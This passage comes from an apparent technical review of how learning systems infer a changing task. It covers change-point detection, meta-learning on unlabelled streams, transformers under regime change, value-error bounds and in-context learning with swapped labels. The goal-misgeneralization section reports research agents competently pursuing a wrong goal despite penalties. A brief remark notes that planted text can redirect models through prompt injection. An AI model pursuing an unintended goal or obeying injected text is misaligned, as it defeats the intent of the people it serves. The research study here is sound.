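where $b_t(r)$ is the probability, just before result $x_t$, that the run length is $r$. Run lengths that predicted the new result well gain weight, and each then grows by one. A share $\lambda$ always goes to the possibility that the next result will come from a new task. To predict that result, the method makes one prediction for each run length and averages them using these weights.

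The slot machine shows how the weights move. A new machine may happen to be the same kind as the old one, so a 10% chance of a new machine gives the same 5% chance of a switch between L and R. Suppose the system was certain of L, and lever 1 then misses twice:

| When the current machine arrived | Before the misses | After one miss | After two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both misses | 90% | 78% | 43% |
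| Just before the first miss | 10% | 22% | 41% |
| Just before the second miss | | | 15% |

On the old L machine, each miss has a probability of 0.2. On a new machine, the first miss has a probability of 0.5, and a second miss right after it has a probability of 0.68. Adding up the chance of L in each row gives 49%, which matches the odds of 0.96 to 1.

The method needs more computation as the record grows, because every step adds another possible run length. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least likely run lengths, which keeps the average computation per step roughly proportional to the expected run length. They also allow the chance of a switch to depend on how long the task has lasted, which suits machines replaced on a schedule. Their method assumes that the tasks before and after a switch are independent, so it carries nothing over from the old task.

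*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (Mellor and Shapiro, 2013) applies the idea to slot machines whose levers have unrelated payout rates. The sampler draws a run length from its posterior, draws a payout rate for each lever using only the results from that run, and pulls the lever with the highest rate. In one version, all the levers change together, so a pull on any of them helps detect a change. In another, each lever changes independently, so pulling lever 1 reveals nothing about a change in lever 2. The estimate for an unused lever therefore gradually becomes less certain, which makes the sampler more likely to try that lever again.

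Mellor and Shapiro also let the system learn the switch rate as it plays, by tracking how many switches may have happened along with the possible run lengths. The number of combinations grows with the square of the time played, so the system keeps only a sample of them. Their family of methods was the most effective of those they compared on data from news clicks and currency trading.

### Meta-learning without task labels

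Tracking run lengths also allows meta-training on data that nobody has divided into tasks. Ordinary meta-training needs those divisions, but a robot's log or a company's sales record may not show where one task ended and the next began. *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (Harrison, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) introduces MOCA, which adds change-point detection to an existing meta-learner. MOCA keeps a separate estimate of the task for each possible run length, using only that many recent examples. It then averages the predictions from these estimates, weighted by the probability of each run length.

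MOCA never has to choose a single switch point. Every part of its calculation is differentiable, so the program can work out how a small change in the weights would affect the final loss. The program can therefore train the meta-learner on a stream that has not been divided into tasks, adjusting the weights so that prediction and change detection work well together.

Harrison and colleagues compared MOCA with *sliding windows*, which use only the last 5, 10 or 50 examples, and where possible with an oracle that was told when each task began. Shortening the window speeds recovery after a change because old examples drop out sooner, but it also leaves less evidence about the current task. In a test on predicting a wave whose height and phase occasionally changed, MOCA performed nearly as well as the oracle and clearly better than the windows at every switch rate. It usually detected a change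 after one example, unless that example also fit the old wave well.

Detection was harder in a variant of the slot machine problem where only a few situations revealed whether the rewards had changed. MOCA outperformed the windows when switches were rare, but only matched them when switches were frequent. By the time MOCA had enough informative situations to detect one change, another might have occurred.

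Another test of MOCA used the movements of professional basketball players, whose intentions change during play. With an LSTM as its meta-learner, MOCA predicted the players' next steps better than an LSTM that received the whole history and could in theory have learned to ignore the irrelevant part. Explicit run lengths therefore helped even though the network already had a memory.

### Networks trained on switching tasks

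A network can also learn to handle switches without a built-in change detector if its training sequences contain them. This follows from Ortega and colleagues' argument that training on prediction leads towards the Bayesian answer for the training family, since a "task" can be a whole sequence with switches in it. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) tested this by training several kinds of network, including LSTMs and transformers, to predict the next toss in sequences of 256 coin tosses where the coin's bias changed at unannounced points.

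They chose rules for placing the switches that let them calculate the ideal prediction exactly. Under one rule, called PTW, a sequence has a 50% chance of a switch at its midpoint, each half then has a 50% chance of a switch at its own midpoint, and so on. The networks had to learn both the biases and this unusual pattern of timing from the tosses alone.

Across 10,000 test sequences, the best training run of each kind of network was close to ideal, although the simplest recurrent network did slightly worse on PTW. Under another rule, LIN, which covers every possible way of dividing the sequence, all the networks matched the ideal predictor almost exactly in every training run. When the switches came at regular intervals, the networks learned when to expect them and did as well as a predictor given the time of each switch.

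The network therefore learns when to expect switches, and this expectation can be wrong like any other prior. Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on PTW or LIN and tested them on sequences with randomly drawn segment lengths. The LIN networks performed much like the exact LIN predictor, which is no longer ideal on such data. The PTW networks were slightly more robust than the exact PTW predictor, but the more closely a network had matched PTW in training, the less robust it was. Performance also gradually declined on sequences longer than those in training.

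Genewein and colleagues caution that they tested only coin tosses and four rules for placing switches. They also suggest, without having tested it, that the ability to infer changes from context may help explain why language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text planted in the input redirects the model to another task.

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) extended the result to transformers that predict numbers from examples. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, they trained transformers on prompts of 30 examples in which one linear rule replaced another somewhere between the 10th and 20th example. They tested the models on 5,000 prompts with the switch after the 12th example. A transformer given only the range of possible switch points closely matched an ideal predictor that averages over all of them.

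Before the switch, that transformer also made worse predictions than one given the exact switch point, because it had to allow for a change that might already have happened. Both transformers' errors spiked right after the switch. The one given the switch point recovered faster, but it too had to learn the new rule from the examples that followed.

Old evidence can still be useful if the two tasks are related. In another test, the coefficients after the switch were roughly the negatives of those before it. A transformer that knew the switch point matched a method that used the old examples to estimate the new coefficients, so it had learned to reuse the old evidence. Likewise, a slot machine player who was sure the machine was L and knows it has changed kind can immediately be sure it is now R.

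Transformers that never see a switch in training don't handle one as well. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear and quadratic rules, with only one rule in each training prompt. Each test prompt gave up to 20 examples of one rule, then up to 20 of the other, and the model had to make a prediction for the second rule. The more linear examples came first, the worse the predictions for the quadratic rule. Extra quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before.

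The order of training also mattered. Models that trained first on linear rules and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest when a prompt switched to a quadratic rule, while those trained on a random mixture of the two were the least robust. The quick recovery may partly reflect a prior towards quadratic rules from the most recent training, which would help less when a prompt switched to a linear rule. Rød and colleagues say their results provide evidence about how interference works but do not measure how badly it affects large language models.

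Tasks can also drift gradually, with no single moment at which old evidence becomes useless. In *Learning to Adapt*, Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026) studied a transformer variant on regression tasks that changed a little at each step. The variant had *gates*, learned controls on how much past inputs count, which lowered the error by giving recent inputs more weight.

### Declaring a new task when the loss jumps

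A cheaper approach than tracking every run length is to watch the system's loss and declare a new task when it suddenly gets worse. One continual-learning algorithm built on MAML does this for each new batch of data:

1. It measures the loss of its current weights, which have been adapting to the current task.
2. It takes a gradient step on the new batch from the original meta-trained weights, and measures the loss of the result on the same batch.
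3. If the current weights do worse than these fresh ones by more than a set threshold, it declares a new task and continues from the fresh weights. Otherwise it keeps adapting the current ones.

Batch size matters as much as the threshold. On the slot machine, a system that assigns nearly all its probability to L has a log-loss of 1.61 when lever 1 misses. A fresh estimate that already includes that miss has a loss of 0.39. With single-pull batches, a threshold below the difference of 1.22 raises an alarm at every miss, or one pull in five on an unchanged L machine, and a higher threshold never raises one. With batches of ten pulls, the typical difference is close to zero on an unchanged machine and about 8.3 after a swap. A threshold halfway between these values would seldom give a false alarm, but the system might have to wait ten pulls to detect a switch.

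Missel and Wang (2025), in *Continual Slow-and-Fast Adaptation of Latent Neural Dynamics (CoSFan)*, use a similar threshold in a system that forecasts videos of simulated physical systems, such as balls bouncing under gravity that pulls in different directions. CoSFan's context is the most recent group of videos. When the physics changes, the context still shows the old system while the video to be forecast shows the new one, so the loss jumps from one batch to the next. The method needs each task to last for a while, which Missel and Wang acknowledge may limit its use. A jump shows that the old estimate no longer fits, but not whether the new task was in the training family.

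CoSFan keeps training as it runs, so it must also avoid forgetting earlier tasks. It stores some old videos and retrains on them, pairing each with a context from the same task. The simplest version labels everything after a detected switch as a new task, even if an old one has returned. Another version groups the stored videos by their task estimates, so it can recognise a task that comes back.

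Missel and Wang compared the two versions in a test where one task appeared once and three others then took turns through 40 switches. Each version could store 500 videos. The simple version ended with only 15 from the rare task, and its forecasts for that task deteriorated. The grouping version kept 125 from each task, and its forecasts stayed accurate. In the main tests, however, grouping reduced performance on earlier tasks by about 21% on average. Missel and Wang suggest that the grouping version sometimes put a video in the wrong group, which would have given the system a context from the wrong task.

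## How a wrong estimate becomes wrong behaviour

A wrong task estimate does no harm until it changes what the system does. On an L machine, a player who gives L a probability of 55% and a player who is certain of L both pull lever 1 and earn 0.8 coins per pull. A player who gives L 45% pulls lever 2 and earns 0.2. The harm from an error therefore depends on which actions it changes and how long the effects of those actions last.

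### From prediction error to lost reward

The bound quoted earlier from *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* puts a limit on this cost:

$$\big|V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{predicted}}\big| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} \;+\; \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P$$

$V_{\text{actual}}$ is the discounted reward the policy earns in the real task, and $V_{\text{predicted}}$ is what the same policy would earn if the system's estimate of the task were right.

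The first term covers errors about rewards. If the system misjudges each reward by at most $\epsilon_R$, the errors add up to at most $\epsilon_R(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots)$, which is $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$.

The second term covers errors in predicting the next state, where $\epsilon_P$ is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next state. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because ending up in the wrong state can change every later reward, and the other because the same error can recur at every step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the "effective horizon" $1/(1-\gamma)$, and that reward errors are less severe.

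In the cheetah example, the loss can equal the first term exactly. Suppose the goal speed is 0.6, but the robot estimates it as 0.7 and runs at that speed. It gets a reward of −0.1 at each step instead of the predicted 0, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ it loses 10 in total, which is $\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$. If it estimates the goal as 1.4 and runs at that speed, it loses 80.

The second term is much less informative. Take $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, no reward error and a transition error of 0.01. An error of 0.01 means that the system puts half a percent of the probability on the wrong next states. The bound is then

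$$\frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.01^2} \times 0.01 \;=\; 99$$

No policy can earn more than 100, so an agent that expects 100 might earn anything from 1 to 100. The bound therefore gives almost no information about how an agent will perform when it is nearly right about the task.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why bounds of this kind are so loose. The usual proof adds a new error at every step, as if the system could misplace another half percent of the probability each time without limit. After enough steps, it has misplaced more than all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the predicted and true distributions still overlaps, which can shrink towards zero but never below it. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound is

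$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;-\; \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_P/2)}$$

In the worked case this bound is 33.1 instead of 99. Lobel and Parr show that no tighter bound is possible under the same assumptions by constructing two worlds whose values differ by exactly that much. The agent in the first world stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, for a total value of 100. The second world adds a 0.5% chance at each step of falling permanently into a state with no reward, which lowers the value to 66.9. A very small error about the task can therefore put a prediction off by a third of the maximum, provided that the event it misjudges is permanent and can happen at any step.

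The full bound in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* adds up the errors from compressing the state of the world into a shorter description, predicting that description imperfectly, and inferring the task. To measure these errors separately, the researchers trained extra networks that received the true task label. The task-inference error was the largest of the three in most of their experiments. They measured errors in predicting the next state, so the share of reward lost to each source may be different.

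A system that predicts values wrongly can also still make the right choice. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows that if a system misjudges the value of each option by at most $\epsilon$, and the best option beats the second best by more than $2\epsilon$, the system still picks the best one. If the lead is $2\epsilon$ or less, the system may choose a worse option, but it loses at most $2\epsilon$ in value. Lobel and Parr give the same factor of two when comparing the best policy for the estimated task with the best policy for the real one.

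On an L machine, a player who gives L a probability of $p$ misjudges each lever's payout rate by $0.6(1-p)$. The levers differ by 0.6, so the condition holds whenever $p$ is above 50%. The error doesn't reduce the player's winnings while $p$ is above 50%, but the player loses 0.6 coins per pull once $p$ falls below that. The cheetah loses a little more reward with every small increase in its error. Both problems are small and have simple rewards, but they differ in how the best action changes from one task to the next.

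### Similar tasks and opposite tasks

Suppose a system has to bring a cart to a target one metre away. Each push should move the cart half of the remaining distance. The system may be wrong about the cart's weight, or about whether someone has wired the motor backwards:

| What the system has wrong | Distance from the target after one push | After ten pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 m | 0.001 m |
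| The cart moves a sixth less per push than expected | 0.58 m | 0.005 m |
| The motor runs backwards | 1.50 m | 57.7 m |

If the system misjudges the cart's weight, the cart still reaches the target, only more slowly. But if it misjudges the direction, every push moves the cart further away, and because the system pushes harder when the cart is further off, its distance from the target grows by half each time. Averaging the pushes for the two directions isn't a safe compromise either, because when the system gives both directions equal probability, the pushes cancel and the cart doesn't move.

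Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) study this difference in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*. They compare the reversed motor to a borrowed laptop whose trackpad scrolls the wrong way, so that habits from years of practice make every swipe wrong. They call tasks *overlapping* if a single policy can do well on all of them without information about which one it faces. Tasks are *non-overlapping* if every policy that has no memory and does not depend on the task does noticeably badly on at least one.

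Benad and colleagues' Actuator Inversion Benchmark contains both overlapping and non-overlapping problems. The overlapping problems vary physical quantities such as gravity, friction or the strength of a walking robot's motors. Most of the non-overlapping ones reverse the effect of every action or swap two control channels, and also vary a quantity such as the length of a robot's legs. They trained the agents on 20 tasks per problem, then tested them, with no further training, on 20 new tasks from inside the training range and 20 from outside it.

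The table gives average scores over all three sets of tasks, scaled so that results on different problems are comparable:

| Agent | What it knows about the task | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Nothing | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Concat | The true settings, as extra inputs | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Decision Adapter | The true settings, which change its weights | 0.75 | 0.77 |
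| DMA | Its own estimate, as extra inputs | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DMA-Pearl | Its own estimate, with PEARL's bell curve and KL penalty | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| DMA*-SH | Its own estimate, which changes its weights | 0.76 | 0.80 |

*Domain randomization* trains one policy on many tasks without information about which task it is performing. On overlapping tasks it scored the same as Concat, which received the true settings, so failing to identify the task did little or no harm there. On non-overlapping tasks it scored 0.41, compared with 0.74 for Concat. These scores show the effect of having no estimate. A confidently wrong estimate could do worse, as it does for the cart with the reversed motor.

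Benad and colleagues propose DMA*-SH, in which an encoder reads a short window of recent steps and summarises its estimate of the task in eight numbers. A *hypernetwork*, a network that produces weights for other networks, turns these numbers into a small set of weights that the policy, the value function and a model that predicts the next state all share. Only the prediction errors train the hypernetwork, so the weights reflect how the world responds to actions. Because the estimate changes the weights, it can multiply features inside the policy, and multiplying by a negative number reverses an action. A policy that receives the estimate as an ordinary input has to build that reversal indirectly.

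On new tasks, DMA*-SH outscored domain randomization by 58.1% on average, Concat by 11.5% and the Decision Adapter by 4.6%. Concat and the Decision Adapter had the true settings, so they could not misidentify the task. The lead over them must come from how DMA*-SH was trained and how it turns an estimate into actions. Its estimates contained less information about the true settings than those of the plain DMA agent. In a simple problem with an unknown mass and a motor that might be reversed, its estimates clearly separated the two motor directions but not the masses. That does little harm, since a similar push works for every mass.

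Benad and colleagues attribute DMA-Pearl's lower score on non-overlapping tasks to its smooth bell-curve prior. The average scores only weakly support this, because plain DMA, which lacks that prior, scored slightly lower, at 0.72. They also warn that errors in the learned world model can spread into the task estimate, and that the method may be less effective when tasks differ in their rewards.

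### When a wrong estimate chooses the next evidence

In the cart example, the system never updates its wrong estimate. A system that keeps learning can do better, since its mistakes produce evidence. But it chooses its actions based on its current estimate, so a wrong estimate also affects what evidence it gets.

The machine that pays 60% of the time on lever 1 and 90% on lever 2 makes the effect easy to calculate. The player knows only L and R machines, always pulls the lever it thinks is better, and picks at random when the odds are even. Its estimate depends only on the net count $n$ of results pointing to L minus results pointing to R:

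- When $n$ is above zero, the player pulls lever 1. The count rises by 1 with probability 0.6 and falls by 1 with probability 0.4.
- When $n$ is below zero, the player pulls lever 2. A payout there points to R, so the count falls with probability 0.9 and rises with probability 0.1.
- When $n$ is zero, the player picks either lever with equal probability. The count rises with probability $(0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35$ and falls with probability 0.65.

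This is a *random walk*, and on both sides the count tends to move away from zero. Let $r$ be the probability that it ever gets back to zero from +1. Either it falls at once, or it rises to +2 and then has to come down two steps, each with probability $r$:

$$r = 0.4 + 0.6\,r^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one applies because the walk drifts upwards. So from +1, the count has a 1/3 chance of never returning. The same argument for −1 gives a return probability of 1/9, so the chance of never returning is 8/9.

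Each time the count is at zero, it therefore leaves upwards for good with probability $0.35 \times 1/3 = 0.117$, and downwards for good with probability $0.65 \times 8/9 = 0.578$. Otherwise it comes back to zero and the process starts again. The probability that the player ends up on lever 1 is

$$\frac{0.117}{0.117 + 0.578} \;=\; 0.168$$

In 16.8% of runs, the player settles on the worse lever, loses 0.3 coins per pull from then on, and becomes increasingly certain that it chose the better one.

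How often the player ends up on the worse lever depends heavily on its first pull. This happens in 6% of runs that start with lever 2 and 27% of runs that start with lever 1.

Pulling the lever that looks better is Bayes-optimal on L and R machines, so this behaviour does not come from a flaw in the policy. The policy is also safe on those machines, because a wrong estimate is soon corrected. A player who mistakes an L machine for an R pulls lever 2, which misses 80% of the time, and the misses correct the estimate. On the new machine, however, lever 1 pays often enough to reinforce the wrong estimate.

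A player who alternated between the levers would always end up favouring R, and would then pull the better lever. Posterior sampling is less reliable. A sampler that draws a new task before every pull sometimes tries lever 2 while it favours L, but does so less often as it becomes more confident. By the same kind of calculation, it still ends up on the worse lever in about 13.9% of runs. Some training methods try to keep exploration from fading when the estimate most needs correcting.

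### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that received clear evidence of its mistake and carried on. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional landscape with obstacles and five coloured spheres, which it has to visit in an order that changes at random between episodes. It receives a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one, and it can observe both.

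In training, an expert bot often accompanied the agent. The bot always visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent received no reward for following the bot, although training did include a separate signal for predicting the bot's position. Following was much easier than finding the order by trial and error, so the agent learned to follow, remember the route and continue alone after the bot left. According to *Goal Misgeneralization*, the page of videos that accompanies the paper, the agent does about as well as the expert when the two are together.

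Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it, incurring repeated penalties, and scored far below zero. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1, so the trained agent's skill made its score worse. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one spot.

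The first kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. It occurs when a system in a new situation can still achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal that was also consistent with its training. The system doesn't need to represent a goal internally. The upside-down agent isn't an example, because its behaviour no longer fits any goal.

The distinction matters because more skill helps with one failure and can worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a biased model of the reward. Improving the model of the world may make the outcome worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more competently. In the slot machine example, a player who is certain that an L machine is an R, but carelessly pulls lever 2 only two times in three, earns 0.4 coins per pull.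 If training removes the carelessness, the player always pulls lever 2 and earns 0.2.

It isn't clear whether the agent that followed the anti-expert had the wrong task estimate or the wrong goal. On one account, its goal was to visit the spheres in the right order, and it was wrong about the order. Its partners in training never made mistakes, so their routes were perfect evidence of the right order. A system that had learned this would treat a mistaken partner as impossible, so no number of penalties could correct its estimate. On the other account, the agent had learned to copy its partner and never tried to find the right order, so the penalties were irrelevant to its goal.

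Both accounts predict the same behaviour in training, and both predict that the agent will keep following the anti-expert. The agent's ability to continue alone doesn't distinguish them either. It shows that the agent remembers a route, but that route could be its estimate of the right order or just what it is copying. The definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't separate the two accounts because it is based only on behaviour, so a wrong task estimate that leads to competent behaviour can also satisfy it.

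Three experiments could help to tell the accounts apart:

1. Let the expert lead the agent through the right order until it has collected several rewards, then swap in the anti-expert. An agent that wants the right order has good reason to keep to the route that worked. If it switches to the new partner's route anyway, the copying account becomes more likely.
2. Train a small separate network to read the correct next sphere from the agent's memory after a few penalties. If it can't, the agent probably never worked out the order. Success would be harder to interpret, because a memory may store information that the agent never uses, as seemed to happen in the untrained networks of Mikulik and colleagues.
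3. Change the estimate directly and see what the agent does. Google DeepMind (2022) reports finding neurons in this agent that encode goal states and social information. If setting the goal neurons to the correct sphere sends the agent there while the anti-expert goes elsewhere, the estimate was the problem. If the agent keeps following, the problem probably lies in the goal, although the researchers might also have changed the wrong neurons.

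The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners, but that wouldn't answer the question, because it would teach the agent both that partners can be wrong and that copying them doesn't always help.

Some other cases that Shah and colleagues describe are easier to classify. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far end ran to the end even when the coin was somewhere else. The coin was in plain view, so there was no hidden task to identify. The agent earned almost the same rewards when the researchers made the coin invisible, which suggests it had never learned to look for the coin. When they trained it with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, it learned to collect coins wherever they were.

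In another game, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. The agent had created this unfamiliar situation by destroying the monsters, but it could see the whole board, so it didn't need to infer that they were gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes switched to collecting apples. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce this kind of failure, though not the one in which an agent followed the anti-expert, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

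One language model's error looks more like a wrong task estimate. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. In each example, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknowns and then gave the answer. The model correctly handled new expressions with one or three unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has none, it responded "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt also stated that the computer gives the value once it knows all the variables. The ten examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question first". If adding an example with no unknowns stopped the needless questions, the error would lie in what the model had inferred from the prompt, because its weights would be unchanged.

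## How language models recognise a task from a prompt

A language model gets its family of training tasks from *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. The text contains many tasks, such as predicting the rating that follows a review or the answer that follows a question, although nobody has divided it up by task. When a prompt contains a few worked examples, they serve as the context. One common account treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference over the tasks met in pretraining.

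*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways the examples in a prompt can help. In *task recognition*, the model identifies a familiar task from the kinds of inputs and labels in the prompt, then answers using what it learned in pretraining. It doesn't matter which label is paired with which input. In *task learning*, the model learns the rule connecting inputs to labels from the examples, so it can follow a rule that it didn't encounter in pretraining.

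### A prompt with swapped labels

Suppose a prompt contains these film reviews, and the model has to supply the last label:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | negative |
| Dull from start to finish | positive |
| I loved every minute | negative |
| The plot makes no sense | positive |
| A delightful surprise | ? |

A prompt might list reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", with every favourable review labelled "negative", and end with a favourable review for the model to label. A model that relies on task recognition will answer "positive", because reviews with these two labels nearly always mean ordinary sentiment labelling. A model that relies on task learning will answer "negative", following the pattern in the examples. The model that answers "positive" has misidentified the task, because it gave the familiar format more weight than the examples that contradict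 it.

With fewer examples, "positive" could be the better answer. Suppose one document of this kind in 10,000 has swapped labels, and 5% of the labels in any document are mistakes. Each example in the table is then 19 times (0.95/0.05) as likely if the labels are swapped as if they are not. The odds of a swap are 0.69 to 1 after three examples and 13 to 1 after four, so an ideal predictor would change its answer after the fourth example. If only one document in a million had swapped labels, it would change its answer after the fifth.

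With random labels, about half the examples would support each rule, and the evidence would roughly cancel out. The model would then choose between the two rules based on its prior and label the last review in the usual way. Random labels therefore make a good test of recognition without learning.

### Separating recognition from learning

Pan and colleagues used this test on 16 classification datasets, with models from three families ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights. They compared three kinds of prompt:

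- Prompts with correct labels, which allow both recognition and learning.
- Prompts with labels drawn at random from the real set, which leave only recognition.
- Prompts with digits, letters or symbols as labels and no wording that gives away the task, which require learning. The assignment of symbols changed from prompt to prompt, because even "0" leans towards "negative" in ordinary text.

With random labels, accuracy hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, did about 10 percentage points better than guessing. With abstract labels, small models mostly did worse than with random ones and barely benefited from extra examples, while large models improved steeply with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the correct words. The improvement was greater on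 sentiment than on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

These results revised a 2022 finding by Min and colleagues that random labels barely reduced accuracy, which suggested that examples mainly help a model recognise a task. Pan and colleagues point out that most of those tests used 16 examples and models of 13 billion weights or fewer. In their own tests, the accuracy gap between correct and random labels widened with larger models and more examples.

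Abstract labels don't perfectly separate learning from recognition. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might treat "0" and "1" as stand-ins for "negative" and "positive", which would be a more advanced form of recognition. Abstract labels also don't contradict anything the model already knows, so a model that can learn them may still fail on swapped labels.

### Swapped labels in newer models

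In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually follow swapped labels but smaller ones could not. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent, with eight examples per prompt:

| Dataset | True label, correct examples | True label, swapped examples | Swapped label, swapped examples |
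|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.7 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 74.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| AG News (topics) | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |

The model split its answers almost evenly between the true and swapped labels. If it had ignored the swap, it would have given the true label for over 90% of the film reviews, and if it had learned the swap, it would have given the swapped label about as often. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples cannot override the meanings of label words in models of this size. The reported "semantic override rate" of exactly zero would be the same for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible.

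The accuracies leave more room for learning. On film reviews, one swapped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so the model was still moving towards the swapped rule when the examples ran out. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, suggest why eight may be too few. They gave the same model up to 128 examples of someone answering questions in character, for instance as a narcissist. Its answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. The curve fits a Bayesian update in which later examples count for less:

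$$\ln(\text{odds after } N \text{ examples}) \;=\; \ln(\text{prior odds}) + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly its effect fades. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, sixteen examples would count for only as much as four do for an ideal predictor. Bigelow and colleagues also tried swapped sentiment labels, which needed substantially more examples than the characters did.

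Model size alone doesn't determine whether a model can learn swapped labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with as few as 1.2 billion weights learned them on tasks where the answer depends on understanding a given text, and some gained more as the number of examples grew. The tests by Krishna Kumar and by Bigelow and colleagues used models of at most 12 billion weights, much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

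In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) put the test question itself among the examples with a wrong answer, such as "gold" as the colour of a lime. Smaller models tended to copy the wrong answer, while larger ones more often relied on what they had learned in pretraining. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that larger models follow swapped labels more readily. Both responses are sensible, because a wrong label is probably a mistake if it appears once, but probably reflects a rule if the labels are swapped consistently.

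Models can also follow the examples too closely. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. The prompts gave eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog to label, such as "barks, fetches sticks". The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none right when all eight were.

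Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". The models gave these words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that this is evidence against the Bayesian account, because a Bayesian should treat varied nonsense as uninformative. The argument is weak, because a Bayesian could reasonably infer from eight nonsense labels that the next one will be nonsense too. The result does show that the words in the label position strongly affect the answer. These models were not trained to follow instructions. An instruction-trained version of one of them, prompted in its usual chat format, showed a gap of only 18 points between balanced and one-sided labels.

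### Attention heads for each process

In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for the parts of a model that carry out each process. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, for each position in the text. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which gather information from earlier positions and add their outputs to that state. After the last layer, the model compares the state with a vector for every word in its vocabulary, and the closest match becomes the most likely next word.

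Yang and colleagues scored every head in two ways. For a head with output $a$, the scores are

$$\text{recognition} = \|P a\|, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } \; a \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\|P a\|}$$

Here $w_{y^*}$ is the vector for the correct label, $w_{y'}$ is the vector for a wrong one, and $Pa$ is the part of the output in the space spanned by all the label vectors. A head with a high recognition score moves the hidden state towards the set of possible labels, while one with a high learning score turns it towards the correct label within that set.

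A simplified example with three words shows the difference. The numbers are the scores that the model gives each word as its next output:

| | "positive" | "negative" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither head | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Recognition head only (adds 6, 6, 0) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Learning head only (adds 2, −2, 0) | 3 | −1 | 5 |
| Both heads | 9 | 5 | 5 |

Without the recognition head, the model answers "film", which isn't one of the two labels. If it lacks the learning head instead, it can only guess between them.

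Yang and colleagues found similar effects when they removed heads from a real model, Llama3-8B. They removed the top 3% of each kind and averaged the results over seven datasets, with eight examples per prompt. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were possible labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%. Some of this follows from how they chose the heads, since removing the outputs that point most strongly towards the labels should make labels less likely.

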